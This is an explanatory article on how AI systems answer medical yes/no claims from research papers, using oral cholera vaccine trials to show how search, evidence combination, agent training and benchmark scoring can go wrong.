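# How reliable are AI systems that answer medical yes/no questions from the research literature?

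## What does it take to answer a medical question yes or no?

Some AI systems answer medical questions from the research literature. A user enters a question or a claim, such as "oral vaccines prevent cholera". The system searches for relevant papers, a language model reads what the search returns, and the system gives a verdict: supported (yes), refuted (no) or not enough information. Researchers call this task claim verification. A language model is a computer program trained on a very large amount of text until it can plausibly continue almost any passage, then trained further to follow instructions and answer questions.

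The systems range from research prototypes that output a single label to commercial agents that browse the web and write a paragraph with references. The commercial ones are already widely used. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (Jung, Diniz and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's figure of 40 million people a day using ChatGPT for health matters, and a count of more than 200 million consultations on OpenEvidence, a service for clinicians.

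To judge whether a verdict is right, researchers often compare it with the answer from a systematic review, in which experts gather and weigh all the research on one question. The experts follow a long procedure to reach that answer, and a yes or no leaves out much of what they learn along the way.

### What one trial can show

The standard test of a treatment is the randomized controlled trial (RCT). Researchers randomly assign people to the treatment or to a comparison, such as a placebo (an inert substitute), and compare the outcomes. Random assignment should make the groups similar in age, wealth and health, so a sizeable difference in outcomes suggests that the treatment caused it.

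Puri, Lopez and colleagues (2013) ran such a trial in a slum area of Kolkata, reported in *5 year efficacy of a bivalent killed whole-cell oral cholera vaccine*. Cholera is a bacterial disease that causes severe diarrhoea and can kill through dehydration. The researchers randomized 3,933 dwellings, whose residents swallowed two doses of either the vaccine Shanchol or a placebo. Over the next five years, 69 of 31,932 vaccinated people and 219 of 34,968 people on placebo developed cholera bad enough to send them to a clinic or hospital, or 2.2 cases per 1,000 people against 6.3. Dividing the vaccine group's rate by the placebo group's rate gives a risk ratio of 0.35. Vaccine researchers usually quote the efficacy instead, which is one minus the risk ratio, or 65% in this trial.

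A rerun of the trial with different families would have produced a somewhat different figure, so researchers report a range around the estimate. The 95% confidence interval in Kolkata ran from 52% to 74%. Strictly, if researchers repeated the trial many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true efficacy. More loosely, the interval covers the values that are plausible given the data. Its width depends mainly on how many people fell ill. Nearly 67,000 people took part, but the estimate rests on 288 cases.

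### Why single trials mislead

Two trials of another oral vaccine, Dukoral, took place in Peru in the 1990s. In one, 1,426 military recruits received two doses of vaccine or placebo. Two vaccinated recruits and 14 on placebo developed cholera, an efficacy of 86% (Sanchez, Vasquez and colleagues, 1994, *Protective efficacy of oral whole-cell/recombinant-B-subunit cholera vaccine*). In the other, Taylor, Cárdenas and colleagues gave two doses to 17,799 children and adults and counted 17 cases among the vaccinated and 16 among the rest, an efficacy of −4% (2000, *Two‐Year Study of the Protective Efficacy*). Someone who had read only one of these papers would answer yes or no to whether two doses of Dukoral prevent cholera, depending on which one it was.

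Chance accounts for some of the gap. If three more vaccinated recruits had fallen ill, the 86% would have dropped to about 64%, and the trial's confidence interval ran from 37% to 97%. The Lima result is just as uncertain. By a rough calculation, 17 cases against 16 is compatible with a vaccine that halves the risk or one that doubles it. The trials also differed in whom they studied and for how long. The recruits were adults, followed for about 18 weeks. Taylor and colleagues enrolled children from the age of two and gave a booster ten months after the first doses. After the booster they counted 13 cases against 32, an efficacy of 61%.

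A trial can also be run badly. A two-dose trial of Shanchol in Dhaka gave the comparison group no placebo, so everyone knew who had received the vaccine. People also moved between vaccinated and unvaccinated districts, which shrinks any difference between the groups.

### How a systematic review proceeds

A systematic review searches for all research on one question by a stated method, appraises it and draws a conclusion. The best-known publisher of such reviews is Cochrane, a non-profit with more than 30,000 volunteer authors. *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (Polzak, Lozano and colleagues, 2025) reports that a review takes 67 weeks on average. *Oral killed cholera vaccines for preventing cholera* (Saif-Ur-Rahman, Mamun and colleagues, 2024) is a fairly compact example of a Cochrane review.

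Reviewers first define the question's population, intervention, comparison and outcome (PICO). Here the population was adults and children without cholera. The intervention was any oral vaccine of killed bacteria that the World Health Organization had vetted for purchase by UN agencies. The comparison was a placebo, another vaccine or nothing, and the main outcome was cholera confirmed by stool culture.

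The team then searched five databases and two trial registers up to 7 February 2023 and found 1,319 records. After removing duplicates they had 826, and they ruled out 798 of those from their titles and abstracts. They read the remaining 28 in full and kept 12, which described five trials. Two people screened the records independently, and a third settled their disagreements. The team accepted only articles in English, so they could have missed a relevant trial.

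The reviewers then appraised each trial for bias under seven headings, including how the researchers randomized, whether participants and assessors knew who had received what, and whether results were missing. This takes judgement, and another reviewer might have been stricter about the Dhaka trial without a placebo, which these reviewers rated at low risk of bias on the blinding of participants. They did so partly because the trial team had also looked at diarrhoea from a different bacterium and found no sign of bias there.

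Where several trials measured the same thing, the team pooled them in a meta-analysis, a weighted average in which more precise trials count for more. Finally, they rated their certainty in each result on the four-level GRADE scale. High certainty means reviewers are very confident that the true effect is close to the estimate. Moderate certainty means it is probably close, low certainty means it may be substantially different, and very low certainty means it is likely to be substantially different. Evidence from randomized trials starts at high. Reviewers mark it down for bias, inconsistency between trials, indirectness (the trials studied somewhat different people or treatments), imprecision, and signs that unfavourable trials were not published. The rating is separate from the size of the effect, so reviewers can be highly certain of a small benefit or doubtful about a large one.

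### Four findings behind one "no"

When the answer to "does this treatment help?" is no, the evidence may be in any of four states.

The treatment may do harm, in which case the whole confidence interval lies on the harmful side of no effect. A negative estimate alone does not establish harm, as the −4% in Lima shows.

A treatment may make no difference to an outcome, but showing this takes a great deal of data, because it requires a narrow confidence interval around zero. The evidence on side effects of the cholera vaccine Shanchol comes close to showing no difference. In a single-dose trial in Dhaka, routine surveillance over 28 days found 121 adverse events among roughly 102,000 people who received the vaccine and 125 in a placebo group of about the same size.

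The effect may remain uncertain even after researchers have studied the treatment. In the same Dhaka trial, the efficacy of one dose in children under five was −13% after two years, with an interval from −68% to 25%. Those data are consistent with anything from a 68% increase in cholera cases to a 25% reduction.

Researchers may also never have studied the question. Saif-Ur-Rahman and colleagues found no trial that measured the protection provided by Euvichol, a South Korean vaccine with the same bacterial strains as Shanchol.

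Harmful, ineffective, uncertain and unstudied treatments call for different decisions. A doctor should stop giving a harmful treatment and has no need to give an ineffective one, but might reasonably offer an uncertain one to a patient with few alternatives. A system limited to three verdicts usually puts harmful and ineffective treatments under "refuted", and puts uncertain and unstudied ones under "not enough information".

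Polzak and colleagues kept more of the distinctions in MedEvidence, a test of 284 questions from 100 Cochrane reviews. The possible answers are higher, lower, no difference, uncertain effect and insufficient data. "Insufficient data" means that the reviewers found no usable study, and "uncertain effect" means that they analysed data without reaching a conclusion. However, Polzak and colleagues classified reviewers' statements of "no significant difference" as "no difference". "No significant difference" often means only that the interval includes zero, as the interval for young children in Dhaka does.

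### Does the oral cholera vaccine work?

The five trials in the Cochrane review had 462,754 participants in Peru, India and Bangladesh. Saif-Ur-Rahman and colleagues did not combine them into one answer. They produced separate estimates by vaccine, number of doses, length of follow-up and severity of disease:

| Vaccine and doses | Outcome | Reduction in cases (95% interval) | Trials | GRADE certainty |
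|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dukoral, two doses with or without booster | Cholera, up to 2 years | 76% (35 to 92) | 2 | High |
| Shanchol, two doses | Cholera, 1 year | 37% (15 to 53) | 2 | High |
| Shanchol, two doses | Cholera, 2 years | 64% (19 to 84) | 2 | Moderate |
| Shanchol, two doses | Cholera, 5 years | 80% (74 to 85) | 1 | High |
| Shanchol, one dose | Cholera, 6 months | 40% (23 to 53) | 1 | High |
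| Shanchol, one dose | Cholera, 2 years | 39% (30 to 47) | 1 | High |
| Shanchol, one dose | Severe cholera, 6 months | 63% (50 to 72) | 1 | High |
| Shanchol, one dose | Severe cholera, 2 years | 50% (40 to 58) | 1 | High |
| Euvichol, any | Cholera | No estimate | 0 | None |

Every estimate in the table favours the vaccine, so a system would be right to return "supported" for "oral cholera vaccines reduce cholera", but more specific claims are harder to judge.

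In the reviewers' wording, two doses of Dukoral protect for two years. The 76% figure combines the recruits, who had two doses and about five months of follow-up, with the Lima participants after their booster. It leaves out the Lima cases after two doses, which were evenly split. That even split is the trial evidence for two doses without a booster in a general population, so "not enough information" would be the more defensible verdict.

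Some of the review's numbers also seem inconsistent with the trials they come from. For two doses of Shanchol at five years, the reviewers give 80%, but Puri and colleagues reported 65% for all five years combined in the same trial. The 80% probably describes the fifth year alone, since the reviewers count fewer participants than entered the trial. For the Peruvian recruits, the reviewers' interval of 81% to 90% is far too narrow for a trial with 16 cases. Results varied sharply between trials both for Dukoral and for Shanchol at two years, yet the reviewers lowered the certainty rating only for Shanchol. These problems don't overturn the finding that the vaccines protect, but a test that scored an AI system against the review's exact figures would repeat them.

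In a later meta-analysis, *Protection from killed whole-cell cholera vaccines*, Xu, Tiffany and colleagues (2025) left out Dukoral, which is now used only by travellers, and added older trials and ten observational studies. From the randomized trials, they estimated that two doses have an efficacy of 55% after one year and 44% after four, whereas the Cochrane figures rise from 37% to 80%. When they excluded the older vaccines, the decline disappeared. The claim that two doses protect for four years is therefore supported either way, but support for the claim that protection fades depends on which trials a reviewer includes.

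Age matters more than any of this. Xu and colleagues put the efficacy of two doses at 31% in children under five and 62% in everyone older. The gap is wider with one dose. The 39% in the Cochrane table averages an efficacy of close to 60% from age five upwards with no detectable protection in younger children. Cochrane's *Oral killed cholera vaccines for preventing cholera*, the summary on its website, states that a single dose reduces cases for two years but gives no information about age. This omission matters in practice because a shortage led the managers of the global vaccine stockpile to switch to single doses for outbreaks in October 2022. The trial in Dhaka supports only a verdict of "not enough information" on the claim that one dose protects a two-year-old. One observational study in the Democratic Republic of the Congo found 50% protection in children under five, and Xu and colleagues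 could not say for certain why its result differs.

The answer also depends on which vaccine a patient can get. The manufacturer stopped making Shanchol in 2023, and by 2025 the stockpile held two versions of Euvichol, which regulators had licensed based on the immune response they provoke. Saif-Ur-Rahman and colleagues thought it reasonable to apply the Shanchol results to Euvichol, since the vaccines produce comparable levels of bacteria-killing antibodies. Some direct evidence now comes from *Evaluation of oral cholera vaccine (Euvichol-Plus) effectiveness against Vibrio cholerae in Bangladesh* (Khanam, Islam and colleagues, 2025), which compared 226 patients who had cholera with 552 who had diarrhoea from other causes. Among the cholera patients, 13% had received two doses, compared with 28% of the others. After adjustment for other differences, this gives 66% protection. Protection was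 79% from age five, but 12% between ages one and four, with an interval from −95% to 60%. A system that accepts only randomized trials should therefore answer "not enough information" on Euvichol-Plus at any age, while one that also accepts observational studies could answer "supported" for people aged five and over.

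## How does a system get from a question to a verdict?

In the earlier example, the trial evidence justifies only "not enough information" on whether one dose of oral cholera vaccine protects a two-year-old. To reach that verdict properly, a system has to find the Dhaka trial among the tens of millions of papers in PubMed, the US National Library of Medicine's index of biomedical research. It then has to detect that the result for young children differs from the overall result, and decline to answer yes or no.

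Clinfo.ai, an open-source web application that Lozano, Fleming and colleagues released in 2023, is an early example of such a system. A language model turns the user's question into PubMed queries, and the software runs them and fetches the abstracts. The model then decides which abstracts are relevant, summarises each of them, and uses the summaries to write an answer with references. Placing retrieved documents in a language model's input is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). RAG does not always make the answer more accurate, partly because any step can go wrong.

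### Writing the search query

PubMed looks for records that match all the terms in a query, so a long question can return nothing. A parent might ask whether one dose will "protect my toddler", while the paper reports "efficacy" in "children younger than 5 years". *SINAI at BioASQ@CLEF 2025* (Dueñas-Romero, Ureña-López and Martínez-Cámara, 2025), which describes an entry to an annual competition in answering biomedical questions, reports that searching with the whole question often returned too few papers or irrelevant ones. Their system therefore runs a second search using only the names of chemicals and diseases, which a small model picks out of the question. For the cholera question, this second search would leave out the number of doses and the child's age, since neither is a chemical or a disease.

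Most newer systems let a language model write the search query. In *Real PMIDs, Wrong Papers*, Saglain (2026) tested this on claims from SciFact, a dataset of expert-written scientific claims paired with the abstracts that settle them. Searching PubMed with the claim itself, minus common words like "the", returned the paired paper in the top five results for only 4 of 64 claims (6%). When a language model wrote the queries, the figure rose to about 20%. Its queries were short, such as "chenodeoxycholic acid energy expenditure", and corrected spelling mistakes in the claims. Both percentages understate how useful the searches were, since another paper may answer the same question.

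Finding one good paper is easier than finding all the relevant ones. *A foundation model for human-AI collaboration in medical literature mining* reports that queries written directly by GPT-4o, a 2024 model, typically found fewer than 10% of the studies in a systematic review. A more elaborate procedure found over 80%, but it took its search terms from the studies included in the review, which a system facing a new question cannot do.

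### Finding and ranking the papers

The search engine may look for matching words or similar meanings. The usual keyword method, BM25, ranks documents by the query words they contain and gives more weight to rare words. Embedding search uses a model to convert each text into a list of numbers, so texts with similar meanings have similar numbers. It can match "toddler" to "children aged one to four", which keyword search would miss.

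Hybrid search combines the two. Lakshmi Narayanan, Narenkarthik and Naren Kumar (2026), in *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs*, scaled both scores to between 0 and 1 and took a weighted average:

relevance = α × embedding score + (1 − α) × keyword score

They tested this on finding the sentence that settles a claim within an abstract already known to contain it, which is easier than searching PubMed. The best weight, α = 0.9, placed a correct sentence in the top five for 94% of claims, against 93% for either method alone. *When Retrieval Doesn't Help (2026)* likewise found differences of only one or two points between search methods on biomedical questions. The wording of the query seems to matter more than the search method.

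Embedding search can do worse on a new subject. Roberts, Bedrick and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval, not hallucinations, will be the limiting factor*, describe a 2020 contest to search the first COVID-19 papers. A basic design from the 1960s won the first round. By the third round, the entrants had data to tune their systems on, and modern methods were clearly ahead.

Many systems then rerank the results with a slower model that compares the question directly with each paper. Reranking can only reorder what the search has found. Deka and Singh (2026), in *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts*, rewrote health claims as PubMed queries and reranked the results. Among claims with a known source paper, that paper ranked first for 20.5% and in the top ten for 22.4%. So when the source paper was in the top ten, it was almost always first. In most of the other cases, the search had probably missed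 it.

Next, the system must decide how many results to keep. Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, had 18 medical experts check the top 16 passages for each of 200 questions. Only 22% of the passages were relevant, and 31% of the questions had no relevant passage at all. The passages contained 41% of the facts that a good answer needed. Keeping more passages raised this share slowly and added more irrelevant text. In *When Retrieval Doesn't Help*, going from five documents to fifty barely changed how much the models' answers overlapped with reference answers.

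When one trial has produced several papers, a system that keeps only a few abstracts may miss other trials. The 12 records in the Cochrane review of cholera vaccines described only five trials, so a system that keeps five abstracts could end up with reports of only one or two.

Consumer chatbots with web search also leave out many studies. Liu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI chatbots find what experts would?*, put questions from 20 new Cochrane reviews to three chatbots and asked for primary studies. The average response cited 39% of the studies the reviewers included. ChatGPT, running GPT-5.5, cited 63%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro cited 17% and listed only about four studies per answer. Each doubling of a trial's size raised its odds of being cited by 50%. Large trials carry more weight in a meta-analysis, so these omissions may matter less than one would expect from the 39% average. They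 matter more when the patient belongs to a group that only small trials have studied.

### Reading abstracts or full text

Most of these systems read only titles and abstracts, which are short and nearly always free. This is a problem for the cholera question, because a result for one age group may appear only in a table in the body of the paper.

Full text is harder to get than abstracts. *DeepSciVerify (2026)*, a system that checks whether a cited paper supports the sentence citing it, obtained abstracts for 95% of 412 papers and full text for 81%. It uses the full text when the abstract is not enough to decide. *Affinage (2026)*, which summarises research on genes, obtained full text for only about 46% of papers. Reading the full text produced 16% more findings at about 15 times the cost, but a language model judge rated the resulting summaries no better than those from abstracts.

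Full text matters more for some claims than the average suggests. *Benchmarking Literature Retrieval for a Model Organism (2026)* examined claims about a slime mould. When the cited abstract lacked the necessary evidence, searching full text improved the ranking of the right paper for 47% of claims and worsened it for 8%. It found little more when the abstract already covered the claim. A system that searches full text only for details like age or dose would get much of the benefit while searching less text, provided it can detect when the abstract is not enough.

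### Judging and combining the evidence

Once it has the text, the system classifies each paper as supporting the claim, contradicting it or doing neither. A natural language inference (NLI) model is a small model trained for this comparison, usually one sentence at a time. Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues gave such a model the five most relevant sentences for each claim and tried three ways of combining its results. The first used only the top-ranked sentence, the second used the highest support and contradiction probabilities among the five, and the third, which performed best, added up each probability across the sentences, weighted by relevance. The system then calculated support and contradiction as shares of their combined total, and gave a verdict if either share reached 52%.

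This rule almost rules out "not enough information". The two shares add up to 100%, so one of them reaches 52% unless the evidence is almost exactly balanced. Five irrelevant sentences with a faint lean towards support would produce "supported". The researchers had tuned the rule on claims that were all either supported or contradicted, but half the claims in their final test were "not enough information". On that test, the NLI model scored 0.32 on macro-F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that counts each verdict equally. Qwen3 8B, a small language model that read all five sentences together, scored 0.79.

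Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues then required the two models to agree, with "not enough information" as the default when they disagreed. The score fell to 0.74 because the weaker model often overruled correct verdicts.

A system can also combine whole papers by counting how many support a yes and how many support a no, as the search engine Consensus does in its Consensus Meter. Some systems weight the votes, and *CoVer* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) presents one for social media posts. A language model labels each piece of evidence as supporting, refuting or irrelevant, and scores it from 0 to 1 on directness, matching details, reliability and informativeness. The software averages the four scores, adds up the averages on each side and picks the side with the larger total. Ties count as "refuted", as do cases where a final check finds the evidence insufficient.

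Medical versions can weight papers by study design. *Too much evidence, too little time (2026)* multiplies each paper's quality score by 1.00 for a meta-analysis and by 0.25 for expert opinion. This helps, but the system still adds up judgements about papers, whereas a meta-analysis pools the measured effects. A meta-analysis would give little weight to a result as imprecise as the Dhaka trial's −13% for children under five, but a count of stances could include it as one full vote for "refuted".

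When the language model combines the evidence itself, it may count the same trial twice. Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026), in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, gave GPT-5.5 the main report of a trial of erenumab, a migraine drug, followed by a later analysis of the same trial and a report of a separate trial. The model correctly identified the independent report in all ten attempts when asked directly, but in separate calls that asked it to combine the evidence, it marked the later analysis as independent confirmation all five times. The same thing happened with an asthma drug and a kidney drug. Telling the model to group reports by trial fixed the error in both cases where the researchers tried this with GPT-5.5. The examples are few, and the error may not change the verdict, but it makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

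### Writing the verdict with citations

In the last step, the system produces a label, often with an explanation and references. References let a reader check the answer, but a reference can be real and still irrelevant to the claim. Saglain asked two small Gemini models for verdicts without search and checked the papers they cited. Of 335 citations, 327 were real PubMed records, but another language model judged only 3 of those relevant to the claim. For a claim about immune signalling, one model cited a paper on children's glasses. With search, about two-thirds of the citations were relevant.

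Models can also cite irrelevant papers. In the audit by Kim and colleagues, fewer than half of the retrieved passages that the models cited were relevant. For Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, experts rated 94% of statements that cited a relevant passage as factual, compared with 85% of statements that cited an irrelevant one. The gap was smaller for GPT-4o.

A reader who opens an answer's citations can find the bad ones but can't tell whether a relevant paper is missing. Roberts and colleagues make this point about searches of patient records, and it applies equally to papers. For example, if an answer about toddlers leaves out the Dhaka trial, nothing on the page shows the omission.

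### Three designs

**Trained classifiers.** Some systems use a model trained on labelled claims to output a verdict directly. *Retrieval augmented scientific claim verification* (Liu, Soroush and colleagues, 2024) describes CliVER, which searches PubMed for clinical trials and passes the abstracts to three such models. The models' combined verdict was more accurate than any single model's.

Classifiers take little compute to run and can score well. Deka and Singh compared several designs on 1,752 health claims, and the best classifier reached a macro-F1 of 0.56, against 0.48 for the best language model that also wrote out its evidence. But this classifier received only the claim and no papers, so it relied on the claim's wording and on biomedical knowledge from its training. Such a system could judge a claim about a new treatment by its resemblance to older claims, and the reader would have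 no explanation to check.

**Single search and reading.** In the most common design, a language model reads all the retrieved abstracts at once and writes the answer. It can compare papers and explain why two of them disagree, but its answer depends on a single search. When Saglain gave models the results of one crude query, they answered "not enough information" for 59% and 70% of claims, although that was the correct answer for only 36%.

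The verdict "not enough information" can therefore mean that the evidence is unclear or that the search failed. A system that never found the Dhaka trial would give the right verdict for the two-year-old, and a test that checks only labels would mark it correct.

**Agents that search repeatedly.** An agent is a language model that can use tools and decide what to do next. It writes a query, reads the results, and either searches again or answers. This should let it recover from a poor first search, but agents don't always search again. Saglain's two agents could search up to four times per claim but averaged fewer than two searches. One answered after a single search on 71% of claims, the other on 55%.

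They also gave definite answers too often. They correctly labelled only 33% and 42% of the "not enough information" claims, while the same models with a single crude search correctly labelled 72% and 81%. On claims with a definite answer, they gave the right one 75% of the time without finding the expected paper, so they were relying on other papers or on memory. Saglain tested only 100 claims on small, inexpensive models, and larger ones may search more carefully.

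### Training an agent to search and report

Developers can also use reinforcement learning to train an agent to search better. This method scores a model's attempts at a task and makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. In *Generating Biomedical Fact-Checking Reports with RL-Enhanced Agentic Search*, Wang, Ma and Ni (2026) used it to turn Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, into an agent called BioCheck.

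BioCheck can search PubMed up to five times and reads up to five abstracts each time. Its instructions tell it to join key terms and their synonyms with AND and OR, to loosen the query if it finds too little, and to look for contrary evidence if everything points one way. It then writes a report in a fixed format:

- Supporting evidence and refuting evidence in separate lists, with a PubMed number, a quoted sentence and any limits on the finding, such as "only in mice".
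- A summary of the reasons on each side, a check that the claim's scope matches the evidence, and a justification.
- A conclusion, which must be "supported" or "refuted".

During training the agent makes eight attempts at each claim. The software scores every report, subtracts the group's average and divides by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes the actions in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely. The score for a report is:

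reward = correct verdict + 0.5 × search + evidence − fabrication

A verdict earns 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The search score is the share of queries that use AND or OR. The fabrication rate is the share of listed evidence with a PubMed ID the agent never retrieved or a quotation that doesn't closely match the abstract.

To calculate the evidence term, a copy of Qwen3.5-4B estimates the probability that each paper's abstract supports the claim, or refutes it if the paper is on the refuting list. Probabilities of 0.5 or less count as zero. The software averages the resulting values on each side and multiplies the average by (1 − e^−N), where N is the number of papers listed. One paper with a probability of 1 scores 0.63, two score 0.86 and three score 0.95. Adding more papers can therefore raise the score only slightly, and a weak paper lowers the average.

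The agent can collect this reward for both lists. Strong evidence on both sides can earn almost 2, about twice as much as the right verdict, which encourages a balanced search. But the formula has no term for study design, so a clear result from a poor study earns as much as one from a good trial.

Training raised accuracy on SciFact from 80.1% to 90.1%. On HealthFC, a set of health claims from published fact-checking articles that the agent had never trained on, accuracy rose from 70.3% to 77.4%. The same agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.2, a much larger model from 2025, scored 81.2% on SciFact and 72.5% on HealthFC. Training that rewarded only correct verdicts reached 89.0% on SciFact but just 72.2% on HealthFC, which suggests that the other rewards helped the agent generalize. The full training also cut fabricated evidence by about 20 points.

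These figures leave out the hardest claims, because Wang and colleagues dropped every claim labelled "not enough information" from training and testing. In HealthFC, that label covers claims with no evidence or conflicting evidence. The reported percentages fit a test of 327 of the dataset's 750 claims, so the test probably left out more than half.

The omission also affects how the agent behaves. Its main instructions list only "supported" and "refuted" as verdicts, and a later message adds "not enough information" only when the searches run out. If the evidence is still unclear after two searches, the agent must keep searching or choose one of the two listed verdicts. No training claim had the label "not enough information", so choosing it could never earn the point for a correct verdict.

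In one of the paper's examples, the agent assessed the claim that azo food dyes, a family of artificial colourings, cause attention deficit disorder and hyperactivity in children. Before training, the agent described the evidence in its report as "conflicting and inconsistent across studies", concluded "refuted", and listed two papers it had never retrieved. After training, it cited better evidence, including a pooled analysis of 15 trials that found a modest effect. It explained that the dyes affect only some children and concluded "supported", which matched the dataset's label.

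Both reports say that some children react and many don't, yet their verdicts are opposite. The verdict depends on whether "cause" means "in some children" or "in children generally", and a reader who sees only the label can't tell which meaning was used. On the cholera question, the same agent might answer "supported" from the trial's average across all ages, or "refuted" from the −13% in young children. Either answer would overstate what the trial found about a two-year-old.

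### Where each error arises

| Step | What can go wrong | Possible result for the cholera question |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the query | The query is too literal, too narrow or drops a key detail | The search misses the Dhaka trial or returns papers on adults |
| Searching | The right paper uses different words, or the topic is new to the search model | The system reports "not enough information" for the wrong reason |
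| Reranking and cutting the list | The system drops a relevant paper or keeps several reports of one trial | The answer rests on one or two trials out of five |
| Reading | The result for young children is only in the full text | The system applies the all-ages efficacy of 39% to a two-year-old |
| Judging each paper | The model treats an uncertain result as a negative one | An efficacy of −13% becomes "refuted" |
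| Combining | The system counts papers instead of trials, or votes instead of effects | Two reports of one trial look like independent confirmation |
| Choosing the verdict | The instructions or the training leave no room for "not enough information" | The system has to answer yes or no |
| Citing | The references are real but irrelevant, or an important one is missing | The reader can check the papers listed but not the one left out |

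## How are the verdicts scored, and what does a score mean?

Researchers test these systems on questions or claims that already have labels and count how often the system's verdict matches the label. The meaning of a score such as "78% accurate" depends on how the researchers calculated it from the matches and on what the labels record. For example, "no" means in one test set that a single abstract reported no effect, and in another that Cochrane reviewers found no effect across all the trials.

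### Accuracy, recall and macro-F1

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the labels. It misleads when one label is much more common than the others. Deka and Singh compared several designs on 1,752 health claims, of which 851 were labeled supported, 495 contradicted ("refuted") and 406 unaddressed ("not enough information"). A program that answered "supported" every time would have an accuracy of 48.6%. The best language model that also wrote out its evidence reached 53.8%, which looks like almost no improvement.

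Other measures treat each label separately. Recall is the share of claims with a given label that the system labels correctly. Precision is the share of the system's verdicts of one kind that turn out to be right. The F1 score combines them and is high only when both are high:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for all the labels. For the program that always answers "supported", the calculation is:

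| Label | Claims | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 851 | 48.6% | 100% | 0.654 |
| Contradicted | 495 | No such verdicts | 0% | 0 |
| Unaddressed | 406 | No such verdicts | 0% | 0 |
| Average (macro-F1) | | | | 0.22 |

The best language model scored 0.48, so macro-F1 shows a difference that accuracy almost hides.

Macro-F1 gives a rare label as much weight as a common one, so it can rank systems differently from accuracy. PubMedQA, a widely used set of research questions, has an official test set of 276 "yes", 169 "no" and 55 "maybe" questions. A system that answered every "yes" and "no" question correctly but called every "maybe" a "yes" would have 89% accuracy and a macro-F1 of 0.64. *Jev in Medicine* (Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho, 2026) reports 78.0% accuracy and a macro-F1 of 0.72 for a single human annotator, who is therefore well behind the hypothetical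 system on accuracy but ahead on macro-F1. Whether a clinic should prefer the system or the annotator depends on how much harm a false "yes" does, which neither measure takes into account. Both also treat calling a harmful treatment "supported" as one mistake, no worse than calling it "not enough information".

A macro-F1 over two labels is also not directly comparable to one over three. Dropping the "not enough information" claims usually removes the hardest label, which raises the score without any change in the system.

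### Seven test sets

| Test set | Where the questions or claims come from | Evidence supplied | Who or what sets the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedQA | Research papers, mostly with a question as their title | The paper's abstract without its conclusion | The paper's own conclusion |
| SciFact | Experts, who rewrote sentences that cite a paper | Research abstracts | Annotators, from sentences in the abstract |
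| HealthVer | Web pages that answer common questions about COVID-19 | Passages from research abstracts | Annotators, from the passage |
| BioASQ yes/no questions | Biomedical experts' own questions | In one phase, papers and passages that experts chose; in another, none | The experts |
| PUBHEALTH | Fact-checking sites and health news | The journalists' articles | The journalists |
| HealthFC | Health questions of public interest | Fact-checking articles | Medical fact-checkers, largely from systematic reviews |
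| MedREQAL | The stated aims of Cochrane reviews | None | The reviewers' conclusion, as GPT-3.5 classified it |

Many researchers change these datasets before using them, for example by dropping a label or hiding the evidence, so two scores reported for the same dataset may not be comparable.

### Tests of reading one paper

PubMedQA gives the system a question and an abstract without its conclusion. The system must work out from the methods and results whether the authors concluded "yes", "no" or "maybe". In September 2026, Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho tested GPT-6 Sol, an OpenAI model, on the 500 test questions, and it got 78.2% right. Jev, a fast and cheap model that chooses between given options and can't write text, got 78.4%. *PubMed Reasoner* (2026), a system that refines its own PubMed queries, reports 78.32%. All three scored about the same as the human annotator.

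These scores are weak evidence of which model is better. With 500 questions, the 95% confidence interval for GPT-6 Sol runs from 74.4% to 81.6%. On difficult diagnostic cases from medical journals, GPT-6 Sol scored 82.4% and Jev scored 59.8%, but PubMedQA showed no difference between them. One possible reason is that experts disagree on many of the remaining questions, so no system can match the labels much more often. The questions and answers have also been public since 2019, so both models may have been trained on them.

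The matching accuracies don't show how often GPT-6 Sol and Jev miss "maybe" questions. GPT-6 Sol recognised only 14 of the 55 (25.5%) and Jev recognised 15, although Jev's recall was about 85% for "yes" and 84% for "no". The human annotator had almost the same accuracy but a macro-F1 of 0.72 against Jev's 0.65, which suggests that the annotator was better at telling when a study is inconclusive.

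Some published PubMedQA scores are inconsistent with the official test. *Comparative Analysis of Large Language Models in Healthcare* (2026) reports accuracies from 59% to 79% and macro-F1 scores from 0.28 to 0.38. On the official questions, a model with 79% accuracy would have a macro-F1 above 0.5 whatever mistakes it made. The researchers may have used a sample in which nearly every answer was "yes", or calculated the scores differently.

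Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues explain that SciFact's annotators marked the gold evidence, meaning the sentences in an abstract that support or contradict each claim, and that claims without such sentences have no label. Users of the dataset either treat those claims as "not enough information" or leave them out. *OpenFC* (2026), an agent that learned to search by reinforcement learning, left them out and reached an F1 of 0.88 on supported claims and 0.82 on refuted ones, an average of 0.85. This average isn't directly comparable with the 0.79 scored by the small Qwen3 8B model in the previous section, because that model was tested on all three labels and was given the right abstract.

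The unlabelled claims cause another problem. *Small LLMs for Biomedical Claim Verification* (2026) points out that they all have an empty evidence field in the dataset. A model that receives this field can predict "not enough information" from the input length alone. Four small models trained on SciFact were then tested on HealthVer, where every claim comes with a passage. Their F1 on "not enough information" ranged from 0.003 to 0.28, while GPT-4o and GPT-5, which had no such training, scored 0.63 and 0.62. The small models seem to have learned to detect the empty field and very little about insufficient evidence.

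HealthVer tests whether a model can tell if a passage from a research abstract supports a claim, refutes it or does neither. In the same paper, GPT-4o, from 2024, had a macro-F1 of 0.53 and GPT-5, from 2025, had 0.42. GPT-5 lost most of its points on supported claims, where its F1 was 0.16. Apparently the annotators labeled many claims "supported" that GPT-5 did not. A model that is stricter than the annotators scores badly, so GPT-5's lower score does not prove that it reads medical evidence less well than GPT-4o.

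### One paper and the whole literature

PubMedQA, SciFact and HealthVer all test whether a system can tell what a given text shows about a claim, whereas a patient or doctor wants to know what all the research shows.

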